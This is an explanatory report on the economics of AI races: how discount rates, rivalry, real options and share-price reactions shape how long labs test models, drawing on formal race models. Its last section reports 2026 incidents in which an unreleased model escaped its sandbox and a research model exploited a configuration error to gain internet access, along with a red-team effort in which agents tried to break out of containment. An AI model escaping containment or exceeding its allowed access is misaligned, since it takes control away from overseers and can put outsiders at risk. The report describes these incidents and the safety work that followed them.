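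If better medicine had already lowered mortality to m₁, the factor in the formula would be exactly 1, and any improvement in quality would make impatient people launch earlier and patient people later. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a more detailed version of the model, where safety work speeds up for a while once the AI exists. When mortality has already fallen, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 percent lengthens the best pause before launch, especially if the initial risk is very high, because patient people can wait for a safer launch with little chance of missing the benefits.

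These results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom notes that counting all possible future generations can make even very long delays worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Deaths during the wait then matter much less than the survival of humanity, and someone who does not discount the distant future has the strongest reason to protect it.

All of these models assume that people discount at a constant rate. Bostrom also describes a kind of impatience that could postpone a launch indefinitely, in which people weigh immediate costs much more heavily than costs slightly further away. He compares it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain this hesitation. Decision-makers who felt this way about the danger of a launch might postpone the launch each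 time the date arrived, even if they had sincerely planned to go ahead. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so he worries about it more when a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

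## Rivals with different discount rates

Competitors seldom discount at the same rate. A laboratory inside a large, profitable company may lose little by waiting a year, while a start-up racing against it needs revenue before its money runs out. This difference can determine which of them wins and how much time the winner has for testing. It also makes slowing down on equal terms harder, although it leaves some room for bargains.

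### Which rival gives up

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players who compete for a prize that goes to the first to cross a finishing line. The winner depends on how much each player values the prize, how heavily it discounts, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has left to go. Often the winner behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition changes the winner's behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage.

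In a small example, two developers take turns. On each turn a developer can stay where it is, advance one step at a cost of 1, or dash two steps at a cost of 4. The first to finish wins a prize worth 6.5, and the other gets nothing. A developer without a rival would take one step at a time, because a dash doubles the cost of each step.

Suppose first that neither developer discounts. A developer two steps from the finish can win on its next turn by dashing, and still make a profit of 2.5. A rival three or more steps away therefore gives up, since any progress it made would only prompt the leader to dash. If both developers are four steps away, they compete to get within two steps. Whoever moves first dashes, the other gives up, and the winner walks the rest of the way, spending 6 in total to win 6.5.

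Now suppose one of the developers has a discount factor of 0.8 per turn, or a rate of about 22 percent a year if its turn comes once a year. A dash from four steps away costs it 4 immediately and puts it in a position worth 3.4 on its next turn, or 2.7 today, so it will not dash. The patient developer now wins when both are four steps away, even if its rival moves first, and it can walk all the way, spending 4 instead of 6.

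| Steps left (patient developer, rival) | Winner if neither discounts | Winner if the rival's discount factor is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Whoever moves first | Patient developer |
| 4 and 4 | Whoever moves first | Patient developer |
| 5 and 4 | Rival | Whoever moves first |
| 6 and 5 | Rival | Patient developer |

*Outcomes of the example, found by working backwards from the finish.*

A lower discount rate thus lets a developer force its rival out from more positions and makes it willing to enter longer races. The patient developer would start from six steps away, while the impatient one would not start from five even if it were alone.

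A modest difference in discount rates is enough when the two developers start level. With these numbers, a rate of 5.5 percent a turn already makes the dash from four steps unprofitable. But Harris and Vickers list other factors besides impatience, and the impatient developer would still dash if it valued the prize at more than 8.5.

### Whether the winner has time to test

In the example, a difference in patience can leave time for testing. Suppose the patient developer has three steps left, its rival has four, and the patient developer spends a turn on tests. If neither discounts, the rival dashes and wins. If the rival has a discount factor of 0.8, dashing is not worthwhile, and if it took a single step, both would be three steps away with the patient developer moving next. The patient developer can therefore test for one turn and still win. If the rival advanced anyway, the patient developer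 would lose by testing for a second turn.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) shows that a tiny head start can drive a rival out, and explains the rival's exit in a similar way. In its model, research loses money at first and becomes profitable only once a firm has enough experience. If two firms both stay in, the one that started first is the first to reach the point where staying to the end breaks even. From then on it will not leave, so the other must. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the start.

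The 1983 model gives both firms the same discount rate. The same reasoning suggests that if the rates differed, a patient firm that started slightly later might reach its break-even point before an impatient one, because the impatient firm gives more weight to the early losses and so needs more experience to break even.

Once its rival has left the race for good, the winner's only loss from testing for another month is that its payoff is discounted for one more month. But the model cannot be used to work out how long a leader could pause while its rival is still watching, because any firm that stops research in the model has to leave the race. A real competitor could come back when it saw the leader stop.

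The follower also has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. In one version of the model, research has two stages, and a firm that is behind in the first stage may still finish it before its rival by luck. In another, firms see each other's progress only after a lag, so the follower can catch up before the leader reacts. When leapfrogging is possible, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a follower drops out only when the gap is large.

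Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader has less room to relax than in their earlier paper. When progress is uncertain, both players work harder as the gap between them narrows, much as in Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race. A leader with a narrow lead has little time to test, however patient it is.

### When each developer waits for the other to stop

Two developers may both want a dangerous race to end but keep racing because each would rather stop second. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that this temptation arises when firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay. Each firm waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped, so the race becomes a war of attrition, in which the firm that holds out longer gets the better outcome.

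In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) worked out the possible equilibria of a game in which two players, whose payoffs may differ, each choose when to concede if the other has not already done so. Conceding becomes less valuable with time, but at every moment a player does better if the other concedes first.

Suppose that stopping first is worth L to a developer and stopping second is worth F, that neither earns anything until one of them stops, and that a disaster hazard of λ threatens both in the meantime. In one kind of equilibrium both keep racing and each may stop at any moment. A developer with discount rate r is willing to go on waiting only if its rival stops at the rate

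rival's stopping rate = (r + λ) × L / (F − L)

If F is twice L, the fraction equals 1. With no disaster hazard, a developer that discounts at 15 percent a year is then willing to wait only if its rival stops at a rate of 15 percent a year, while one that discounts at 3 percent needs a rival that stops at only 3 percent. So the patient developer is five times as likely to stop at any moment, and it stops first in five cases out of six. The patient developer has to stop at the higher rate to keep the impatient one willing to wait, but this result is hard to believe as a forecast.

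Hendricks and colleagues also find equilibria in which one player concedes immediately. In this example either developer could concede, so the theory does not predict which one will. It seems more natural for the impatient developer to do so, since it has good reason to give in at once if it expects its rival to hold out for years.

A shared danger makes the difference in patience less important. If the rate of disaster, λ, is 10 percent a year, the patient developer's stopping rate is 25 percent and the impatient one's is 13 percent. The probability of disaster before either stops is then 21 percent, compared with 28 percent if both discount at 3 percent and 17 percent if both discount at 15 percent. Impatience shortens this contest because neither developer earns anything until one stops. Firms that earn profits while they race, as in *Racing to Ruin*, don't have this reason to end it quickly.

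### Bargains between patient and impatient rivals

An agreement on equal terms lasts only if its least patient member prefers to keep it. In the repeated game where each developer earns 3 a period by holding back, 5 by rushing once and 1 after cooperation fails, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep holding back. If a breach takes two years to notice, a developer that discounts at 3 percent a year has a factor of 0.94 over that time and would hold back. One that discounts at 40 percent has a factor of 0.45 and would rush, however patient its partner is.

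Unequal terms could keep the agreement in place. If the patient developer gave its partner 0.2 of its payoff of 3 in every period, the partner would earn about 3.2 by holding back, just enough to make rushing unattractive.

Rivals who differ in patience can also make gains that equally patient rivals could not. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) showed that players with different discount factors can both benefit by trading payoffs across time. Suppose two developers share profits of $1 billion a year, starting now, and one discounts at 40 percent and the other at 3 percent. An equal split is worth $1.52 billion to the impatient developer and $16.9 billion to the patient one. If the impatient developer instead takes all the profits for the first two years and the patient one takes all of them afterwards, their shares rise to $1.67 billion and $31.9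 billion, although total profits are unchanged.

The deal is hard to sustain from the third year, when the impatient developer has nothing left to gain from it. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that many such trades cannot be equilibria, however patient the players are. If a renewed fight would bring each developer $300 million a year, the patient one has to leave the impatient one at least that much every year, for ever. A plan that gives the impatient developer the whole first year's profits and 30 percent afterwards is worth $1.61 billion to it and $23 billion to the patient one. In practice the impatient developer would need slightly more than 30 percent, to outweigh any quick profit from cheating.

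In *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) construct equilibria in which players carry out the trade during a finite opening phase. In the permanent phase that follows, each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it.

A patient AI lab might leave the early market to an impatient one in return for a promise to develop more slowly later, when the models are more dangerous. But the impatient lab would then collect most of its reward before its restraint mattered most. Payments spread over the whole period would give it a stronger reason to keep its promise, but it would value them less because many would come later.

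### Impatience from lack of money

A company's finances can force it to act impatiently. Dasgupta and Ghosh repeat Lehrer and Pauzner's point that players who care only about money may still discount differently because lenders charge them different interest rates.

The risk of running out of cash has an even larger effect. Suppose a start-up with a finished product has a 3 percent chance each month of failing to raise more money, and releasing the product would end this risk. The risk adds about 37 percentage points to its effective discount rate. If that rate is otherwise 15 percent, a month of testing costs the start-up 4.2 percent of its payoff instead of 1.2 percent.

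Lack of money can also slow a firm down. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) models a patent race in which firms without enough cash need outside investors, who cannot check how hard the firm works. The investors take a share of the profits from winning, so the firm has less reason to work hard. A firm is therefore more likely to win the more cash it has and the less its rivals have.

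Schroth and Szalay tested this on American drug patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Companies often file several related patents together, so the economists treated a firm's patents as the prize of one race if the firm filed them in the same week and received them in the same week. They matched the winners to the accounts of listed companies.

The records do not show who lost each race, so the economists had to infer the other competitors. For each race they chose four firms that owned the most important earlier patents cited by the new ones, and ten other drug companies that looked most likely to win. They then estimated how each firm's chance of winning depended on its cash, its total assets and its experience with similar patents. Firms may build up cash because they expect to win, so the economists used earlier financial data and the characteristics of rivals to isolate the effect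 of cash.

In races for the most cited patents between 1995 and 1999, a firm's average chance of winning was 8 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash, a typical difference between firms, raised that chance by 4.7 percentage points, or almost 60 percent. A similar increase in total assets doubled it. Schroth and Szalay found that, from 1985 onwards, cash had a significant effect for all but the least cited quarter of patents. In the late 1990s, firms with twice as much cash also spent about twice as much on research and development.

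These results support the view that money helps firms win, but the study did not measure discount rates or include small private companies. Drug companies also race for patents before clinical trials begin, so the richer firms' success shows that they could afford more research, but not whether they used their advantage to test more carefully.

### AI labs with unequal rates

The main AI race models of 2026 assume that rivals share the same discount rate. Gan gives all labs one rate, Fudenberg and Koh do the same for firms in both of their papers, and Fernández Domingos and Han use a single discount factor for their two players. The closest models vary something other than the discount rate. *Racing to Ruin* allows for an irrational rival that never stops, and it mentions a 2024 model by Koh and Sanguanmoo in which AI firms differ in risk aversion but do not compete. Economists have studied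 unequal discounting in other markets, and Dasgupta and Ghosh cite work on companies that compete on price.

Gan's racing hurdle gives a rough idea of how much the difference could matter. In his baseline with three labs, each lab's monthly hurdle is 7.5 percentage points from the contest for the prize plus three times the lab's own monthly discount rate. If the contest stays the same and the labs have equal odds of winning, a lab that discounts at 3 percent a year has a hurdle of 8.25 percent a month. The hurdle rises to 11.25 percent for a lab that discounts at 15 percent a year and 17.5 percent for one that discounts at 40 percent.

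| Discount rate per year | Racing hurdle per month | Value of the race | Value of a 69-month common rule | Length the lab would choose for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 8.25% | 24% | 79% | 69 months |
| 15 percent | 11.25% | 20% | 40% | 48 months |
| 40 percent | 17.5% | 14% | 9% | About 34 months |

*Values are shares of a lab's full payoff, after discounting and the risk of disaster. The race lasts 18 months with a 75 percent chance of disaster, and the common rule has a 6 percent chance. All figures extend Gan's formulas to labs with different rates, partly by interpolation.*

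The hurdles describe each lab's incentive when all three put half of their compute into research. They are not a solved equilibrium, because a change by one lab would alter the odds and the other labs' best choices. At that point, another month of delay reduces cumulative disaster hazard by about 8.3 percent. The lab that discounts at 3 percent has no incentive to change its speed. Either of the others would gain by raising research to the maximum of 95 percent if its rivals stayed at half. It would finish 3.4 months before them, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 39 percent, but the industry's chance of disaster would rise from 75 to about 77 percent.

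Gan finds that in his baseline, if one lab changes its pace slightly, the others have no reason to change theirs. If the prize were larger relative to the value of each lab's business, the others would change pace in the same direction as the first lab, and if it were smaller, in the opposite direction.

Impatience does more harm to an agreement. For a lab discounting at 15 percent, the slow common rule that is best at 3 percent would still be worth twice as much as racing. A lab discounting at 40 percent would rather race, even with a 75 percent chance of disaster, because under the rule its payoff would be nearly six years away. It would accept a common pace only if the takeoff period lasted no more than about 56 months.

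Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leads to a similar conclusion. In their example with a rising hazard, firms that discount at 10 percent a year can keep to a slow pace forever, but firms that discount at 40 percent cannot. One firm of each kind could not keep to a slow pace on equal terms either, because the impatient firm would still gain by racing, no matter how patient its rival was.

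### How one impatient rival affects the others

A patient developer can lose a lot from a delay if its rival is impatient. Suppose the developer discounts at 3 percent a year and whoever releases second gets nothing. If the rival plans to test carefully and will need 18 months on average, the rival hazard is 0.67 a year, and a month's delay reduces the developer's payoff by 5.6 percent. If the rival is impatient, skips the tests and will need only a year on average, the loss rises to 8.2 percent. That is more than the 6.6 percent the developer would lose if the rival stayed careful and the developer's own discount rate rose to 15 percent.

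One impatient company can make a whole field less safe. If four patient developers each add a month of testing, a fifth that refuses still poses its full hazard to each of them. Some of the four may respond by cutting their own tests, which raises the hazard for the rest.

The danger from an impatient rival depends on how much work it has left. If its product is nearly finished, impatience gives it a reason to release quickly, and a shortage of cash strengthens that reason. If it still has years of research ahead, impatience and a shortage of cash make it more likely to give up, as the developer five steps from the finish does in the example. After the rival drops out, a patient competitor can spend longer on testing.

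## Testing as an option to wait, and how competition erodes it

A month of testing may also reveal a fault so serious that the developer should not release its product at all. The chance to cancel makes waiting valuable even if nobody can repair the fault.

Suppose a product has an 80 percent chance of being safe and earning $10 billion, and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and costing its developer $30 billion. Releasing it now is worth $2 billion on average. If the product is unsafe, a month of testing would have a 60 percent chance of revealing it, and the developer would then cancel the release. Waiting for the test is worth $5.6 billion on average before discounting, and $5.5 billion at a discount rate of 15 percent a year. If the developer had to release the product whatever the test found, the month would only cost it money.

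Discounting alone could hardly reverse this choice. The developer would do better to release immediately only if its effective discount rate, which includes the threat from rivals, exceeded about 1,200 percent a year. But a single rival could raise the rate that far if the developer expected the rival to arrive in about a month and would then lose the whole payoff.

### How long to hold out

Economists call such a choice a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something. The standard treatment, in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), concerns a project's market value, not its safety. A firm can pay a nonrefundable cost I at any time for a project worth V, which rises and falls unpredictably. By waiting, the firm can see how V changes and avoid paying if V collapses.

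The firm should invest once V reaches

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

If V is as likely to drift down as up, so that its expected growth is zero, b is given by

b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²)

where r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, the typical size of a year's rise or fall. Higher volatility raises the threshold because the firm has more to learn by waiting.

With a volatility of 30 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, b is 1.67, and the firm should wait until the project is worth 2.5 times its cost. At a discount rate of 40 percent, b is 3.52 and the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost. Under a simple profitability test, the firm would invest whenever the project was worth more than its cost.

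An impatient firm may act later despite its lower multiple, because V can itself depend on the discount rate. If the project earns a permanent stream of profit with no expected growth, V is the yearly profit divided by r. The firm that discounts at 5 percent then invests once the yearly profit reaches 12.5 percent of the cost, while the firm that discounts at 40 percent waits until it reaches 56 percent. Impatience leads to earlier action only if the payoff comes as a lump sum or soon after the investment.

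Safety testing resembles this model only loosely. A project's market value keeps changing while the firm waits, but a test produces new information only while someone runs it, and eventually there is little left to find. Testing can also lead to repairs, whereas waiting does not improve a market. The multiples of 2.5 and 1.4 therefore can't be used to decide how long to test. More generally, taking an irreversible step gives up the chance to decide against it later, a loss that is easy to overlook. That chance is valuable only if the opportunity still exists after the wait.

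### How a rival lowers the threshold

The simplest way to include competition is to add the rival hazard to the discount rate in the formula for b. The firm then accepts a lower multiple.

| Discount rate per year | No rival | Rival expected in 3 years | Rival expected in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.50 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| 15 percent | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| 40 percent | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.20 |

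*Project value, as a multiple of cost, at which a firm should invest. Volatility is 30 percent, and a firm that invests first keeps the whole project.*

A rival three years away affects the most patient firm about as much as raising its discount rate from 5 to 40 percent. When the rival is one year away, the three firms behave almost identically.

The survey *Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out that this approach does not explain why the rival moves when it does. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, studied firms whose investment decisions depend on each other and found that competition greatly affects timing. The firms in his model add capacity to a shared market and invest when a project is worth little more than it costs. They commit to their plans in advance, so this happens without any of them trying to invest first.

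Competition can also prolong the wait, as the economist Helen Weeds showed. Her *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (working paper 2000, journal article 2002) considers two firms that can each pay to start a research project. The race then works as in Loury's model, except that the value of the patent fluctuates.

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, the volatility of the patent's value is 30 percent and each active project succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year. A firm without a rival would start research when the patent was worth 3.1 times the research cost. With two firms, one starts at 1.4 times the cost and the other at 3.4. The first firm's threshold is not far above 1.25, where a lone project breaks even. The leader is more likely to win the patent, but the follower pays for research only if the patent has become more valuable, and their expected payoffs are equal.

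At a volatility of 50 percent, a lone firm would wait to start until the patent was worth 5.3 times the cost, but two rivals can both wait until it is worth 9.6 times the cost. A firm that started earlier would set off a patent race, because its rival would have much less reason to wait and would follow once the patent was worth 4.5 times the cost. The short head start would not make up for the lost chance to see how the patent's value develops. Each firm must still trust the other to wait, because an early rush is also an equilibrium.

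Weeds finds that joint delay becomes more likely when the patent's value is more volatile or each project's chance of success is lower. She reports the same for a higher discount rate, because it reduces the present value of a research cost paid later. But the effect of the discount rate depends on how fast the patent's value is expected to grow. With 50 percent volatility and no expected growth, joint delay is possible under her formulas at a discount rate of 5 percent but not at 15 percent. If expected growth also rises by ten points, to 10 percent a year, joint delay remains possible at 15 percent.

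Strategic delay is less likely when the choice is whether to release a finished product. A firm holds back from starting research because its rival would have time to respond, but a rival cannot respond to a release that captures the whole market. Weeds notes that in that case two equal firms will act as soon as doing so is even slightly profitable.

### When a disaster would ruin both sides

Tan applies this kind of reasoning to two states that are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability p, in which case the state that went first gains V. Otherwise, a disaster costs each state R. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

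going first: pV − (1 − p)R − I

going second: −(1 − p)R

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/p, the preemption threshold, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

A state that counted its own losses in full would deploy only if its payoff from going first were positive, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − p)R)/p. A planner who cared about both states would count the disaster twice, once for each state, and wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − p)R)/p. The table shows these thresholds for an 80 percent chance of success.

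| Threshold for V | Disaster costs each state 10 times I | Disaster costs each state 20 times I |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Positive payoff for the first state | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Best for both states together | 6.25 | 11.25 |

*Multiples of the cost of deployment, calculated from Tan's formulas.*

Tan calls the range between the top two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The range is wider when the possible disaster is worse.

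The discount rate does not appear in any of the three thresholds. It affects how V grows in Tan's model, but the thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, when one of the states is about to deploy. Two perfectly patient states would therefore have the same preemption threshold as two very impatient ones. Giving the second state a share of the prize would raise that threshold. If a disaster costs 10 times I, a share of 40 percent raises it to 6.25, the level that is best for both states.

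Patience may still matter to the race as a whole. In Weeds's model, too, the first firm moves when leading and following are equally attractive, but the discount rate matters there because both payoffs include the future. Tan leaves the value of waiting to later research. He also cites the economists Growiec and Prettner, who argue that a greater risk of extinction makes people discount the future more and invest less in preventing extinction.

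The preemption threshold also leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Suppose V is 3 times I and a disaster would cost each state 10 times I. Going first has an expected payoff of −0.6 times I and going second −2 times I, but if neither deploys, both get zero. Deploying is therefore rational only for a state that is fairly sure its rival would otherwise go ahead. Tan assumes that each state is this sure, since he models a race already under way. He accepts that reliable monitoring could remove the pressure to deploy while a rival is still far from being able to do so. Near the end of the race, monitoring could make matters worse, because a state that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

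### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also make firms deploy later than would maximize their combined profits. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it for one period first. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe system before the next period. Testing never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. The two systems may have the same faults because developers build them in similar ways, so a firm that waits can learn from its rival's launch as well as from its own tests.

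The table gives two examples in which the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe technology earns $10 billion each period, and an unsafe one costs the firms that deploy it $90 billion in total. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps 60 percent of the market when its rival enters later.

| Choices now | 14 percent chance that the technology is unsafe, test finds 80 percent of faults | 11.2 percent chance, test finds 95 percent |
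|---|---|---|
| Both deploy | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Firm deploys, rival waits | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Firm waits, rival deploys | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Both wait | 2.0 | 3.9 |

*A firm's expected payoff over both periods, in billions of dollars, calculated from the formulas of Choi and colleagues.*

With the riskier technology and the weaker test, each firm does better to wait whatever the other does. Both therefore wait, each hoping to learn from the other's launch, and earn $2 billion each, although they would earn $2.3 billion each if both deployed. With the safer technology and the better test, each firm does better to deploy, because the test already reveals most of what a rival's launch would, and the larger market share outweighs the rest. Both would earn slightly more if both waited.

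Both examples give the two periods equal weight. If the firms cared half as much about the second period, they would wait in both cases, and waiting would also give them the highest combined profit. Impatience makes these firms more cautious because early deployment has an expected loss in the first period, while its benefits (information and market share) come later.

Choi and colleagues find that when the two systems share only some of their faults, a larger first-mover advantage makes a rush more likely. If the danger increases and all else stays the same, the main problem changes from rushing to waiting too long. If the danger is high enough, neither firm would deploy early even if they coordinated.

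Excessive waiting hurts only the firms' combined profits. If a disaster would do enormous harm to outsiders and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm deploys early, so the firms' reluctance to go first may protect the public.

This result differs from Tan's mainly because of who suffers in a disaster. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits loses nothing when its rival's system fails, and can still learn from the failure. In Tan's model, the disaster harms both sides, so waiting offers no protection. Learning from a rival's launch makes sense for faults that developers can correct after release, but not for a failure that nobody would survive.

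### Waiting for a safer version

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to make a dangerous technology safe. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance to the next level in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the top level of knowledge, deployment carries no risk of disaster.

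Suppose that both states are at the middle level and expect to wait until one of them reaches the top. Each then has an even chance of winning safely. A state will break the wait only if

chance of disaster < e × a / 2

where e is the harm from losing the race as a fraction of the harm from a disaster, and a is the chance that an attempt to deploy ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If losing is 60 percent as bad as a disaster and an attempt has a 50 percent chance of ending the race, a state will act when the risk is below 15 percent. If losing is only 30 percent as bad, it will act only below 7.5 percent.

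The states do not discount future payoffs, so all they lose by waiting is the chance to act first. With a discount rate, a state that mainly feared defeat would have more reason to wait, because a later defeat would matter less to it, while a state that mainly wanted the gains from victory would have more reason to hurry.

A lagging state gains less from waiting, because its rival may win before it has learned enough. Stafford and colleagues find that the lagging state gives up on early deployment if losing would not be very bad or its technology is too weak to succeed. But if it badly wants to avoid defeat and has a reasonable chance of success, it deploys technology it barely understands. Catching up can then make it more careful, since it can deploy an equally powerful system more safely. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by deploying early itself, partly to end the race before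 the laggard causes a disaster.

Safety research can also make states less willing to wait, which offsets some or all of its benefit. In one example, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy it immediately. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard is willing to wait, and above 20 percent the leader is too. Reducing the risk of a single deployment from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Reducing it further makes the race safer, because both states already deploy as early as they can.

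## How investors have priced late products and delayed AI models

Share prices can be used to test these models' predictions. When a listed company announces that a product will be late, investors immediately revise their valuation of it, and economists can measure the change. On average, the change is much larger than discounting can explain. Such evidence is scarce for AI labs because OpenAI is private and Google's lab is part of a far larger company. Anthropic began trading only in November 2026, and its shares rose on the morning it announced a delay.

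### Missed launch dates

In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 firms that had publicly announced a delay to a new product. They measured each firm's abnormal return, the part of its share price change that the market's overall movement does not explain. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 4 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is minus 5 percent. The announcements reduced the firms' market value by 5.25 percent on average, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

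At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, postponing all of a firm's profits by about six and a half months would reduce its value by 5.25 percent. But a late product postpones only its own profits. If the product makes up half of the firm's value, it would have to be 13 months late for discounting alone to produce the same loss, and if it makes up a fifth, about three years late. At a rate of 15 percent, the delays needed would be a third shorter, but the smaller product would still have to be two years late. Some of the 101 products may have been that late, but discounting is unlikely to explain the average loss.

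Competition could fairly easily explain a loss of 5.25 percent. Suppose the product makes up half of the firm's value, is three months late, and will earn nothing if a rival launches first. A rival expected in about three years is then enough to produce that loss. Hendricks and Singhal found that the competitiveness of a firm's industry, the firm's size and its diversification all helped predict how its shares would react to a delay.

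A company that misses a promised date has usually run into a problem, so investors may also conclude from a delay that the product is worse than they thought, that it may never work, or that the managers do not know how their own projects are going. In the same example without a rival, discounting over the three months costs the firm 1.2 percent of its value. If the announcement also persuades investors that the product's chance of success is about 83 percent instead of 90, the total loss is again 5.25 percent. The share price would have fallen almost as far if the managers had admitted the problem and kept to the date.

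Hendricks and Singhal's later study, *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* (2008), examined the accounts of 450 listed firms with delayed products. Over the three years around the announcement, the median firm's return on assets, its profit relative to what it owns, fell by 2.7 to 3.4 percent more than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Sales relative to assets fell by 5.9 to 11 percent. Smaller firms and firms that had been more profitable suffered most. Firms whose shares had done worse around the announcement also tended to have worse profits, so investors seem to have been reacting to real problems. But the accounts cannot show whether the delays caused the declines or an underlying problem caused both.

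The 5.25 percent fall is therefore a poor estimate of what a month of safety testing costs. A company that has promised no date can add a month without announcing anything, and one that delays a working product to test it has less bad news to reveal. Managers may still fear the fall, and those whose pay depends on the share price have a reason to cut testing to meet a promised date, even if most of the fall reflects problems that launching on time would not solve.

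Drug developers have a more direct estimate of the cost of delay. In *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development*, a study from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2024) estimate that a day's delay loses about $500,000 in sales. Running a late-stage clinical trial for another day adds roughly $40,000 in costs.

The share of the $500,000 due to discounting depends on when the patent expires. Suppose a drug sells steadily until its patent expires 12 years after the planned launch, and the company discounts at 10 percent a year. A day's delay postpones the whole stream of sales, which costs about $350,000, and removes the last day of protected sales, worth about $150,000 today. A perfectly patient company would also lose $500,000, but all of it would come from the lost last day. The $500,000 is lost sales, so the lost profit is smaller.

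### How long AI labs have waited

AI labs have delayed both releases and training by a few weeks to half a year. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the company was unsure how safe such a new technology was.

Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025) that OpenAI had begun giving employees and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Cutting testing from six months to a week saves a company with a 10 percent annual discount rate about 4.7 percent of its payoff. If the company also expects a rival in a year, on average, and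 would lose everything once one arrived, the saving rises to 41 percent. These figures are consistent with competitive pressure, though more efficient testing could explain some of the cut.

In 2026 dangerous incidents pushed the labs to slow down. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. An unreleased model had earlier escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. By 2 September it had paused some training too, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited an open letter that both companies had endorsed. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wished that the labs would pause "proactively"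 next time, before they lost control of anything.

OpenAI's pause in September was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted less than a month. It also benefited outsiders, because the agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

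Constantin estimates that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August requires about 20 percent extra compute, which is the most precise figure for the overhead of these measures. If all of a lab's research bore that overhead, a fixed supply of chips would do five sixths as much research. If, as Gan assumes, speed grows with the square root of compute, progress would slow by about 9 percent, and a year's work would take about 13 months. Permanent monitoring can thus delay a lab every year by as much as a single pause would.

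Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share offering that it had delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month. It put off this first and most general stage of training while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one shows that Anthropic recognised the possible cost but not how large it expected that cost to be.

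On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend and value. This was probably a more detailed account of the delay in the prospectus, since both concerned pretraining and the theft of weights. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

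| Delay | Length | Stated reason | Cost with no rival | Cost with a rival expected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the first Claude | About six months | Doubts about the safety of a new technology | 4.9% | 42% |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Less than a month | A model had gained access to the internet | Under 0.8% | Under 9% |
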